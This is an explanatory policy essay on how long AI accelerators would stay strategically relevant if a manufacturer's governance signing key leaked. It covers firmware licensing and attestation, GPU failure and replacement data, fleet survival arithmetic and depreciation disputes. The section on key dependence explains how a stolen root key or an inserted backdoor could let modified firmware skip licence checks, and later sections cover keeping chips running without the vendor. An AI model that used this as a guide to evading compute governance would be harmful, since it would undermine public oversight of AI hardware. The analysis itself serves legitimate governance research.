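# How long an ungoverned AI accelerator generation stays strategically relevant

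## What is an ungoverned accelerator generation, and what would it mean for it to stay relevant?

An AI accelerator is a data-center chip built for the arithmetic behind modern AI, which mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, keeps data on over 180 accelerators. Its main test for including a GPU or TPU is whether someone has trained a notable model on it or a major cloud company rents it out for machine learning.

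Several proposals for governing AI would build controls into AI accelerators, and these controls would rely on a cryptographic key that the manufacturer fixes in the silicon. If an outsider obtains the matching secret key and the manufacturer cannot replace the built-in key, nobody can rely on the controls in any chip already sold with it. A family of chips in this state is an ungoverned generation. The harm would depend on how long the chips stay strategically relevant.

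### Training, inference and generations

Accelerators are used for training and inference. Training makes a model. Thousands of linked chips adjust the billions of numbers inside it over weeks or months, and they must exchange results throughout. Inference uses the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write code. A single chip or a small linked group can serve an inference request, and one request seldom depends on another. A stock of old chips scattered over many buildings may therefore be nearly worthless for a large training run but still quite good for inference.

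A generation is a family of accelerators sharing one design. Nvidia has released a new generation every two or three years, sometimes with a larger-memory version in between.

| Generation | Chip | Released | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | Peak 8-bit operations (trillion per second) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | V100 | 2017 | 32 | 0.9 | 125 (16-bit) | 0.06 |
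| Ampere | A100 | 2020 | 80 | 2.0 | 624 | 0.3 |
| Hopper | H100 | 2022 | 80 | 3.35 | 1,979 | 1 |
| Hopper | H200 | 2024 | 141 | 4.8 | 1,979 | 1 |
| Blackwell | B200 | 2024 | 192 | 8 | 4,500 | 2.3 |
| Blackwell | B300 | 2025 | 288 | 8 | 4,500 | 2.3 |
| Rubin | Rubin | 2026 | 288 | 22 | 17,500 | 8.8 |

These are Nvidia's published peak values for the main server version of each chip, rounded. Rubin's are the values Nvidia announced at the start of 2026. Bandwidth is how fast the chip can read its own memory. "8-bit" means the chip uses eight binary digits for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but need less storage and less computation, and Epoch AI notes that developers have been moving towards them. The V100's matrix units have no 8-bit mode, so its entry is for 16-bit numbers.

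An H100-equivalent, the unit in the last column, is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, usually measured by peak 8-bit operations per second. A thousand A100s make about 315 H100-equivalents, and a thousand B200s make about 2,300. The unit lets us add up the capacity of different chips, but it is crude. An H200 counts the same as an H100 despite having three-quarters more memory, which is what matters for some inference work. From the V100 to Rubin, peak arithmetic grew about 140-fold, bandwidth about 24-fold and memory ninefold, so old chips have fallen much further behind in H100-equivalents than in the other two columns.

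### How the controls depend on one key

Hardware-enabled governance means controls built into chips that report on, limit or license their use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty such mechanisms by how close each is to working. They range from monitoring that cloud companies could do today with their billing records to on-chip meters that still need years of research. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes one of the more ambitious designs, which adds a second "guarantee" processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to the AI chip. The extra processor could verify roughly where the chip is, or cap the total computation used to train a model.

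Offline licensing is plainer, and it shows how much depends on one key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likens a licence to a temporary password. It unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until the owner obtains another. A fairly detailed version comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. It relies on digital signatures, which use keys in pairs: a private key makes the signature, and a public key, which anyone may see, checks it. With a root key in the silicon, the scheme works roughly like this:

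1. At the factory the manufacturer fixes a public key in the chip. This is the root key. The manufacturer keeps the matching private key secret.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip itself) carries the manufacturer's signature. Without a good signature it does not start.
3. The firmware contains a second public key, the regulator's. With it the chip checks a licence, a small file that names that particular chip, has a higher serial number than any licence used before, and grants a number of clock cycles.
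4. The chip records the licence as used, counts down as it works, and halts at zero unless another valid licence is waiting.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which an H100 at full speed would use up in about six days.

Nvidia GPUs already do something close to step 2. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the driver gives a small security processor the firmware's location, along with a hash (a digital fingerprint), a public key and a signature. The processor starts the firmware only if the signature verifies. Since a forger could also send a public key with the firmware, the chip needs a root key already inside it to authenticate the one it receives.

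Usage reports go in the other direction, from the chip to whoever is checking. Nvidia burns a unique private key into each H100's fuses during production, according to the security company Edgeless Systems, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. In a process called attestation, the chip signs a measurement of its firmware with the private key, so that a remote checker can confirm that a genuine chip is running genuine software.

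Stealing the manufacturer's signing key does far more damage than extracting the device key from one H100, which only lets the attacker impersonate that chip. Petrie points out that someone with the signing key can make modified firmware look legitimate, and that this firmware can leave out the licence check. It would then run on every chip that trusts the same root key, at almost no extra cost per chip. Petrie adds that an attacker doesn't need to steal the key if they can persuade an employee of the manufacturer to insert a backdoor.

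Most other failures can be repaired, at least in principle. If the regulator's key leaks, the manufacturer can put a new one in the next firmware release and then advance a one-way counter in the chip so that it refuses older releases. Ordinary firmware bugs can be fixed the same way, although Petrie warns that a chip last updated before a flawed release can go on using that release indefinitely. The root key can't be replaced like this because it sits in memory that the factory writes once, such as fuses or, in a design that Ansari describes, mask ROM, whose contents are part of the chip's physical pattern. Any message telling the chip to trust a different key would also have to be signed with the old one, and a thief who has the old key can sign messages as easily as the manufacturer.

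Spare key slots would keep the chips governable in some cases. A chip could leave the factory with several public keys and a fuse for cancelling each. After a leak, the manufacturer would sign new firmware with the second private key, and that firmware would cancel the first. The H100 may have a similar feature, because the Nvidia product brief that Petrie quotes lists "key revocation" among its secure-boot functions. It is unclear how many spare keys the H100 holds, if any. A spare helps only if the thief did not get both private keys, the flaw is not in the fixed start-up code that checks the firmware, and the update reaches the chip in time. An owner who wants to escape the controls has a strong reason never to install the update.

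### What exists in December 2026

The case is still largely hypothetical. H100s already have signed firmware, protection against old firmware, device keys, and counters that track the chip's operations, but the licences are not in use. Ansari judges the counters a weak basis for governance because firmware can access them and they were designed for debugging. Ansari cites an estimate that purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would then take four years to spread.

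Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware-only licence might reach already-sold chips within a year. No such scheme is in operation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also considers firmware licences for current chips possible, but "very unlikely to be secure against state actors" unless someone also monitors the chips, for instance with security cameras.

Nvidia does have a reporting tool, Fleet Intelligence, which uses an agent on the customer's servers to send Nvidia data about the chips. In Nvidia's technical description, the chip signs measurements of its own state with certificates that go back to Nvidia's root of trust, and a remote service compares them with the expected values. This attestation works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin but not on Hopper, which gets only the monitoring. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing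 Reuters, describes estimating a chip's location from the signal delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers, which is about as accurate as locating a computer by its internet address. That may be accurate enough to show which continent a chip is on, but it would not identify the building.

Nvidia first presented its Fleet Intelligence software as optional and read-only, and said that its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. But on November 30, 2026, it announced that it will require the software for neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out accelerators) outside the United States. Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 data-center GPUs so far, a small part of what Nvidia has sold. It can help an auditor notice that chips are missing, but it cannot switch them off.

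The main American bill on the subject is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips, especially to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on March 26, 2026, but it was not law as of early December. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, said the act was going into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill. On December 3, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a set of chip restrictions for the final defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), though that item does not list the bills.

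Even if the Act passes, it need not put any new control into the chips themselves. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists the possible mechanisms as on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. The committee's text allows a year after enactment for the first requirement. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) criticizes the text for allowing two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. On that schedule, an Act passed this month might not bring stronger mechanisms until late 2030.

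People also disagree about whether the tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

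If the signing key for Blackwell leaked tomorrow, the reports from those chips would become doubtful, but their owners would gain little freedom they do not already have. A leak would be serious for a later generation that governments had allowed to be distributed more widely because they trusted its licences. The A100 and H100 have never had working limits on their use, so for now their history is the best evidence of how long an ungoverned generation would stay relevant.

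### Three kinds of life

A chip's lifespan can be defined in at least three ways. Its physical life is how long it works before it fails beyond repair. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads its cost in the accounts. Its economic life is how long it earns more than it costs to run and more than the best other use of its power and space would earn.

A chip's accounting, economic and physical lives can easily differ. Suppose a company writes a chip off over six years, switches it off after seven because a new one would earn more from the same electricity, and sells it to a buyer who runs it until it breaks in year ten. The accounting life was six years and the physical life ten. The economic life was seven years for the first owner and three more for the second, who perhaps had cheap power or could not buy anything newer. For governance, the physical life sets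 the outer limit. The other two help to predict when chips change hands and how many reach that limit.

### Three measures of relevance

A chip that still runs is not necessarily relevant. The simplest measure of a generation's relevance is its share of world compute, meaning its share of the installed base (all accelerators in operation), counted in H100-equivalents. This is the right measure when the danger is relative, for example when a government worries that someone outside the rules could build more or better AI than everyone inside them. The share half-life is the time it takes for this share to fall by half.

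A narrower test is usefulness for frontier training, meaning whether somebody could still use these chips to train one of the most capable models of the day. The historical measure is the frontier lifespan, the time from a chip's release to the last top-ten training run known to have used it. Developers in the historical record could buy newer chips, so this measure may understate how long a developer who couldn't buy them could keep using old ones for frontier training.

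Relevance also depends on what the stock can do in absolute terms, meaning how many copies of a given model it can run or how capable a model it can train, regardless of what anyone else has. This matters for dangers with a fixed threshold. If a model with a certain level of ability is enough to help someone build a weapon, a stock that can train or run that model is still dangerous even when the rest of the world has a hundred times more compute.

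An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose the key leaks when the generation makes up 2 million of the world's 10 million H100-equivalents. The largest training run at that time uses 100,000 H100-equivalents for three months and produces a model with some worrying ability. Four years later, a tenth of the ungoverned chips have failed, leaving 1.8 million H100-equivalents, while the world total has grown to 200 million. The largest run now uses 2.5 million. Better training methods have also cut the computation needed for the first model to a tenth, so 10,000 H100-equivalents can train it in three months.

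The generation's share has dropped from 20% to 0.9%. Its owners could not match the largest run even if they put every surviving chip in one building. Yet the stock that could once have trained 20 copies of the worrying model side by side could now train 180. This increase comes from the tenfold gain in training methods, without which the number would have fallen to 18.

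## How soon do data-center accelerators wear out?

In the invented example above, a tenth of the ungoverned chips failed within four years, or about 2.6% a year. Published claims about the real rate vary widely. The operators of a supercomputer in Illinois counted the chips they had to replace and found losses of less than 1% a year. A widely repeated figure puts losses at 9% a year, and a widely repeated quotation puts the lifespan of GPUs at only one to three years. The low numbers are better supported, but they come from small samples of chips that were not yet old.

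### Where the 9% figure comes from

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training for the company's largest Llama 3 language model, which ran on 16,384 H100s. The job stopped 466 times, including 47 planned stops for firmware upgrades and similar maintenance. Meta attributed about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty GPUs and the links between them caused 148, and the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the processor, caused 72.

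Writing for Tom's Hardware in 2024, Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, extrapolated from these numbers to a failure rate of about 9% a year. The article doesn't show the working, but this reproduces it:

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9.1% a year

(One of the inputs may be off. The article gives 148 as 30.1% of the 419 interruptions, when it is really 35%. If the percentage is right and the count wrong, the answer drops to about 8%.)

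The calculation treats each of the 220 interruptions as the permanent failure of a different chip. Meta's paper counts interruptions, not replacements, so its numbers can't be used to calculate a rate of permanent failure. It reports that the job needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days, but that doesn't prove that the chips were all fine, since automation can also remove a bad server from a job and leave it for a technician.

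The 9% figure now circulates without the calculation behind it. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?*, a news article that draws on CNN Business, cites the data scientist David Bader as saying that about 9% of GPUs fail each year, compared with roughly 5% of ordinary processors. The article gives no source for Bader's numbers, but they clearly match Shilov's.

The same method gives a much lower figure for a later Meta job. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The Llama 3 run had about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs to a server. Faulty GPU processors used to be the top cause but had dropped to 7.4% of interruptions, and memory now led with 22.9%. If the listed interruptions occurred at the stated average rate, they cover about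 74 days, and Shilov's method then gives roughly 3% a year. Meta credits the drop in processor faults to work on specific failure modes and to isolating misbehaving GPUs aggressively. The annual figure fell by two-thirds partly because Meta got better at isolating bad machines, so it is not a good measure of how long silicon lasts.

Counting every failure as a dead chip can greatly overstate wear, as data from Meta's older research clusters show. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months of data from two clusters with 24,000 A100s between them. The larger cluster had 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, or about 2.4 per server and 0.3 per GPU each year. If every failure had killed a chip, Meta would have lost 30% of that cluster's A100s in a year. But many of the failures were unrelated to chip wear.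 The main cause was a driver bug in late 2023, file storage in the spring of 2024, and network links on a handful of servers that summer. The rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days as these problems came and went.

### Why an interruption is not a dead chip

In a large training run the chips work in step, so when one stops they all stop. The fault behind the stop can be quite minor. Here is roughly what happens when an A100 or H100 finds an error in its memory:

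1. The chip stores extra check bits along with its data. If a single bit flips, it corrects the error and carries on. If two flip together, it can detect the error but can't correct it.
2. It stops the program that was using the bad memory, so that wrong data don't spread, and marks that stretch of memory as off limits. On a large training run this is enough to interrupt the whole job.
3. At the next reset, it substitutes a spare row of memory for the faulty one, which engineers call row remapping. Each chip can do this up to 512 times.
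4. If no spare row is left, or the errors keep coming back, the operator replaces the GPU.

NVIDIA lists row remapping as a feature of Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell. The V100 lacks it and can only retire up to 64 pages of bad memory.

The best public record of these repairs comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) found in *Story of Two GPUs* that the recovery features dealt with 92% of uncorrectable memory errors on Delta's H100s. In one case, though, a double-bit error crashed a user's job and kept the server out of use for 19 hours before it returned to service.

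The share of failures that a simple restart fixes varies widely between operators. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs in which it fixed 73%. The remaining failures needed a reset, a repair or a replacement, and only replacements remove a chip from the stock. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a newer deployment in which 89 of 99 recorded failures resolved automatically.

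### How many chips operators replaced

Delta's operators replaced four of 448 A100s over 895 days, all because the chips would no longer start. They replaced two of 608 H100s over 146 days, because of memory errors that remapping could not fix. Those are annual replacement rates of about 0.4% for the A100s and 0.8% for the H100s. In the same periods the A100s had 14,821 critical errors, or thousands for each A100 replaced, and the H100s had 1,821.

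Six replacements are too few to estimate the rates precisely. The 95% confidence ranges run from about 0.1% to 0.9% a year for the A100s and from 0.1% to 3% for the H100s. Conditions on Delta are also fairly gentle. Water cooling keeps the chips at around 40°C on average, and average utilization was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s. A company that trains models around the clock might well see higher losses. Kokolis and colleagues found that technicians swapped GPUs about three times as often on one of Meta's two research clusters as on the other, and suspect heavier workloads were the reason. They don't give the swap rates.

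Evidence on older chips is thinner. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, served language models for a year on a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s. This suggests that old chips can keep running, but the team had first stress-tested the GPUs and discarded the weak ones. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran its Summit supercomputer, with more than 27,000 V100s, from 2018 until late 2024. This shows that a large fleet can stay in service for six years, but not how many of the original chips lasted that long.

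*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. The figure covers hardware in general, so it doesn't show how often GPUs fail permanently. But it suggests that an owner without vendor support would struggle to keep whole servers running.

Little public data exists on Blackwell replacements. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports unreliability and backplane downtime in the GB200 NVL72, a rack that joins 72 Blackwell GPUs. The backplane is the wiring that connects the GPUs, so at least some of the trouble was outside the chips. The report also dates from August 2025, early in the product's life, when such problems are normal. Meta had similar problems with a rival chip, AMD's MI350X. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the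 training-failure rate on those chips has more than halved from its peak and is approaching that of Meta's Nvidia fleet.

### The one-to-three-year claim

The claim that data-center GPUs last one to three years comes from a single person whose identity nobody has confirmed. In 2024 Tech Fund, a technology investor who posts online, quoted someone who claimed to be a principal generative-AI architect at Alphabet. This person reportedly said that a GPU survives one to two years, or three at most, at the 60 to 70% utilization usual at cloud companies. Shilov repeated the quotation but warned that Tom's Hardware could not verify the speaker. He still thought the claim had merit, because modern chips give off 700 watts or more, which puts a lot of stress on a small piece of silicon.

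This is very hard to reconcile with the data from Delta. If three years were the limit, most of the A100s there should have died within 895 days, but fewer than 1% did. Delta's utilization was somewhat lower than what the architect described, but the difference between 51% and 65% seems unlikely to explain such a large gap in failures. The second-hand V100s also suggest a longer life, since they were still good for a year of work after their first owners retired them. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, has said that GPUs shipped six years ago are still running at full utilization, but she has an obvious interest in saying so, and we don't know how many others died.

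Perhaps the architect meant how long a cloud company keeps a GPU on its most demanding work, which is a financial decision, but only the architect could confirm this. In the news article that quotes Bader, the economist Tim DeStefano estimates a physical life of five to ten years. His estimate fits the operators' records much better, but the article gives no data to support it.

### What makes accelerators fail

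Engineers often describe hardware failure with a "bathtub curve". The failure rate starts high because some units have manufacturing defects, then stays low for a long time, and rises again as the remaining units wear out.

Delta's record shows the first two parts clearly. The machine had a critical GPU error every 0.15 hours during testing, before it opened to users, and every 1.4 hours afterwards. A few bad units caused many of the early errors. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the Delta study, found that one GPU out of 848 produced 99% of the most serious type of memory error. The replacement counts above leave out this testing phase, so they understate how many brand-new chips a buyer would lose. The omission matters less for an ungoverned generation, because most of its chips would already be past their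 early failures by the time the key leaked.

Nobody has published data on how failure rates rise as these chips wear out, at least not from a large fleet. Delta's error rate showed no clear upward trend in two and a half years, so wear-out had not visibly begun by then, but it could still begin in year five or year eight.

Memory looks like the weak point of newer generations. Delta's H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as its A100s. Most of the difference comes from capacity, since these H100s have 96 GB and the A100s 40 GB, but Cui and colleagues also suspect lower signal voltages and taller memory stacks that trap heat. Both chips allow at most 512 remappings of faulty memory rows to spare ones. Remapping failed eight times on the H100s in 146 days and never on the A100s in 895 days. The B300 has 288 GB, so more B300s may fail this way if Nvidia has not added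 spare rows.

Repeated heating and cooling can also loosen the contacts outside the silicon, because the chip, its solder and its circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm up. The server then can't detect the GPU, an error that appears in Nvidia's logs as the GPU having "fallen off the bus". Delta's A100s had this error ten times. A reset or a better connection may be enough to fix it.

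Many failures start outside the accelerator. Kokolis and colleagues found 40 "lemon" servers, 1% to 2% of each cluster, that repeatedly caused jobs to fail. The root cause was a GPU in 28% of them, ordinary memory modules in 21%, and the internal connections between components in 15%. Network cards, power supplies and other parts caused the rest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes several power events that knocked out a site's entire fleet at once. Cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job.

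Many of these faults are easy to fix. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026), a paper on network cards at a hyperscaler, reports that taking the card out and plugging it back in solved 63% of cases for the company's own card and 39% for vendors' cards.

### How many chips would be left?

If a constant fraction r of the working chips fails each year, the share still working after t years is (1 − r)^t. The table shows this share for the rates above.

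| Yearly loss | Where the rate comes from | Left after 3 years | After 6 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Delta's A100 replacements | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| 1% | Round number just above Delta's H100 replacements | 97% | 94% | 90% |
| 3% | Shilov's method on Meta's later job | 91% | 83% | 74% |
| 9% | Shilov's method on the Llama 3 run | 75% | 57% | 39% |

More than half the chips would still work after six years even at the 9% rate, which almost certainly overstates permanent failures. The better evidence suggests that roughly nine in ten would still work at that point if their owners look after them.

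The ten-year column is less reliable because its figures don't include any wear-out. If losses instead stayed at 1% a year for five years and then doubled every year, to 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%, 93% of the stock would remain after six years but only 47% after ten. No published record rules out this pattern.

### Running chips without the maker's help

The operators in these studies could send broken hardware back to the vendor. The owner of an ungoverned stock might not, either because export rules forbid the service or because the owner doesn't want to reveal where the chips are. A failed GPU is then probably lost permanently, unless an independent shop will repair it. High-bandwidth memory is particularly hard to replace because it is built into the GPU package and can't be swapped like a plug-in module.

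The owner can still move working GPUs between servers, which makes a large difference to how many servers are complete. If each server has eight GPUs and 1% of GPUs are lost each year, then after six years 94% of the GPUs work, but only 62% of the servers still have all eight. At 9% a year, 57% of the GPUs work and about 1% of the servers are complete. An owner who strips some servers to fill others can use nearly all of the surviving GPUs in complete servers, while one who can't must run many servers with missing GPUs.

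Cao and colleagues show that people can do this sort of work without the manufacturer. They mounted used V100s on boards that take four GPUs each, and bought second-hand motherboards, processors and network cards. They keep 10% extra GPUs as spares. With no outside supply, a reserve of that size would last nine or ten years if 1% of the GPUs were lost each year, but only about one year at 9%. Spares for an old generation can also be very cheap. By March 2026 a V100 cost about $60 in bulk, so 13 spares for a 128-GPU cluster cost less than $800.

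Newer designs may be harder to keep running this way. Kokolis and colleagues expected the GB200 to change the unit of repair from a server to a whole rack. Owners have fewer sources for a replacement 72-GPU rack backplane than for a used motherboard.

Software support is another problem. A driver patch fixed one of the main sources of GPU failures on Meta's A100 clusters. The driver also loads the chip's firmware, so an owner who refuses updates to stay outside the controls would miss fixes like that one. Missing updates probably matters less for an old generation, because Nvidia has had years to find its worst bugs.

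If failures do become more frequent as the chips age, they will disrupt large training runs long before they disrupt inference, because an inference operator can move work from a failed server to another. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes and needs 10 minutes to restart, so it makes progress only 44% of the time. If the same chips failed twice as often, a failure would come every nine minutes and the job would never finish restarting. Meta's method restarts only the affected group of GPUs while the others keep training. This cuts the stall to three minutes and raises useful time to 80%. With twice the failures, useful time would still be about two-thirds.

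## What do owners' depreciation schedules show, and who was right in the 2025 dispute?

Most accelerators probably still work after six years, so owners will usually retire them for reasons other than failure. Companies rarely publish their retirement plans, but they do publish the number of years over which they spread the cost of their servers. Between 2020 and 2024, the hyperscalers (the largest cloud and data-center operators) raised it from three or four years to five or six. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, argued that AI hardware is useful for only two or three years and that the longer schedules would understate costs by $176 billion. If chips stopped being worth running that soon, an ungoverned generation would lose strategic relevance much faster than its failure rate suggests.

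### How depreciation works

A company that buys a server doesn't count the whole price as a cost in the year of purchase. It spreads the price over the server's expected useful life, and accountants call the yearly portion depreciation. Under the usual straight-line method this portion is the same every year:

yearly depreciation = (purchase price − expected resale value) ÷ useful life

Suppose a company buys $6 billion of servers that bring in $3 billion a year and cost $0.5 billion a year to run. It expects to use them for six years and get nothing for them at the end.

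| | Cost spread over three years | Cost spread over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation in years 1 to 3 | $2 billion a year | $1 billion a year |
| Profit in years 1 to 3 | $0.5 billion a year | $1.5 billion a year |
| Depreciation in years 4 to 6 | None | $1 billion a year |
| Profit in years 4 to 6 | $2.5 billion a year | $1.5 billion a year |
| Total profit over six years | $9 billion | $9 billion |

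The longer schedule triples the reported profit in the first three years, although the servers earn the same money either way. The difference reverses in the last three years.

The book value is the part of the price that the company hasn't yet depreciated. On the six-year schedule, it is $3 billion after three years, so if the company scrapped the servers then, it would have to report a $3 billion loss. If it decided after two years that the servers would last only four years in total, it would spread the remaining $4 billion over the next two years, doubling the yearly charge to $2 billion. It would not change the profits it had already reported.

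The choice of schedule matters most while purchases are growing. A company that spends a steady $6 billion a year eventually books $6 billion of yearly depreciation on either a three-year schedule (three batches of servers at $2 billion each) or a six-year one (six batches at $1 billion each). But if its purchases go from $6 billion to $12 billion and then $24 billion, the charge in the third year is $14 billion on the three-year schedule and $7 billion on the six-year one. The hyperscalers' purchases are growing. Elder reports in *Big tech's $680bn buy-now-book-later problem* that Morgan Stanley forecasts Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet could book over $680 billion of depreciation in four years.

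Resale value can greatly reduce the difference between schedules. If the company expects to sell its $6 billion of servers for half price after three years, it depreciates only $3 billion, or $1 billion a year, which is the same annual charge as on the six-year schedule with no resale. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, makes this point against critics who compare only the number of years.

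### What an accounting life is evidence of

*Depreciation of GPUs* (Usvyatsky, 2025) explains that under American rules, a useful life is management's best judgment of how long the equipment will benefit that particular company. The auditor has to accept this estimate, and any change to it needs evidence that will stand up to an audit. A six-year schedule is therefore decent evidence that the people with the best data on a fleet expect to use it for around six years. But it is still an estimate, and management benefits from a longer one.

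Cooper thinks managers also have a reason to be realistic, because an overlong schedule eventually leads to higher charges or a loss on hardware retired early, which they must explain to investors. That is true, but the embarrassment comes years after the benefit, perhaps to a different manager.

An accounting life is much weaker evidence of a retirement date, partly because it usually covers servers and networking equipment as a class. Usvyatsky notes that when companies such as Amazon and Alphabet lengthened their schedules in 2022 to 2024, many of their data centers mostly held ordinary processors. The companies set one useful life for servers in general, then bought a lot of GPUs, and probably never decided specifically that GPUs last six years.

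A server can keep running after its depreciation schedule ends. Its book value is then zero, and its reported profit rises because there is no more depreciation to subtract. According to the PwC accounting guide that Usvyatsky quotes, an asset's useful life may differ from both its economic and its physical life.

### How the schedules changed

The table gives the schedules for servers, in years.

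| Company | Around 2020 | In 2025 | Latest change up to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3, then 4 | 5 or 6 | Cut some servers from 6 to 5 in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | 3, then 4 | 6 | Raised from 4 to 6 in July 2022 |
| Alphabet | 3, then 4 | 6 | Raised from 4 to 6 in January 2023 |
| Meta | 3 to 4 | 5.5 | Raised from 5 to 5.5 in January 2025 |
| Oracle | 4 | 6 | Raised from 5 to 6 in June 2024 |
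| CoreWeave | – | 6 | – |
| Lambda | – | 5 | – |
| Nebius | – | 4 | – |

The figures for the last three companies, which are neoclouds, come from SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). The hyperscalers state theirs in their annual reports.

Amazon started the trend in January 2020 by lengthening its server depreciation schedule from three years to four. SiliconANGLE attributes this to slower progress in ordinary processors and to Amazon's wide range of customers, some of whom would rent older servers. The other companies followed, and the effect on profits was large. Alphabet's 2023 extension alone added $3 billion to its expected earnings for the year, according to Elder. Most of the extensions came before the huge purchases of AI chips, so the companies didn't originally make them to have their AI spending look less expensive, although the longer schedules now have that effect.

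The two changes of 2025 went in opposite directions. Amazon cut the useful life of a subset of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI. The change reduced its net income by $677 million over the first nine months of 2025. Amazon also decided to retire some equipment early, which, according to Cooper, cost it about $920 million in accelerated depreciation and related charges. In the same reporting season, Meta extended the useful life of most of its servers and network equipment to five and a half years.

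Amazon and Meta can reach different numbers under the same rules because each must base its number on its own plans, and they use their chips differently. Amazon rents servers to outside customers, who can ask for something newer. Meta doesn't rent out computing power, so it can move an old GPU to a less demanding internal job without needing a customer to pay for it. Some commentators instead took the contrast as proof that managers pick whatever number they like. In September 2026, Cooper still put the usual range at five or six years.

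### Burry's case

*The Useful Life Question* reports that Burry, in a series of public posts, accused Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle of understating depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 through 2028. Roytburg (2025), in *The 'Big Short' investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*, reports Burry's estimates that the practice would inflate profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta. Burry called the practice one of the more common frauds of the modern era.

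Nvidia used to release new data-center chips about every two years and now does so every 12 to 18 months. Burry infers from this that each generation loses its economic value sooner. He puts the hardware's useful life at two to three years, about half of what the companies assume.

His total is reasonable if the three-year life is right. Switching from a six-year schedule to a three-year one raises the yearly charge on new equipment by a sixth of its price (1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6). A shortfall of $176 billion over three years is about $59 billion a year, so the companies would need to own roughly $350 billion of equipment less than three years old. They probably own more than that. Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, expected eight large companies to invest over $300 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025 alone, and cites a McKinsey projection that about 60% of such spending goes to computing hardware.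 Three years at that rate would be about $540 billion of hardware.

But the total depends heavily on the assumed life. If the correct life is five years, the yearly charge on new equipment rises by only a thirtieth of its price, and the shortfall on the same equipment drops from $176 billion to about $35 billion. In a similar calculation from September 2025, which Roytburg cites, *The Economist* found that three-year schedules would cut the five companies' yearly pre-tax profits by $26 billion, or roughly 8%, and that two-year schedules would double the loss. Burry's yearly figure is larger, probably because it covers later years, when the companies would own far more equipment.

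Several other people made versions of the same case:

- Jim Morrow, who runs the investment firm Callodine Capital, had been warning of a "tsunami of depreciation" for months. He told Roytburg that he had no long positions in technology (holdings that gain when prices rise), so he would benefit if technology stocks fell relative to others.
- Richard Jarc, an analyst at Uncovered Alpha, put the real life at one or two years. He thinks that demand for older chips like the H100 depends on AI companies selling their services below cost with investors' money.
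- Kshirsagar puts it at one to three years, and worries that long schedules let the biggest companies offer artificially cheap AI services until their customers can't easily leave. Part of his evidence is the unnamed Google architect whose claim about GPUs wearing out within three years is so hard to reconcile with operators' replacement records. His other argument is that Nvidia's GB200 runs inference four to five times as fast as the H100.
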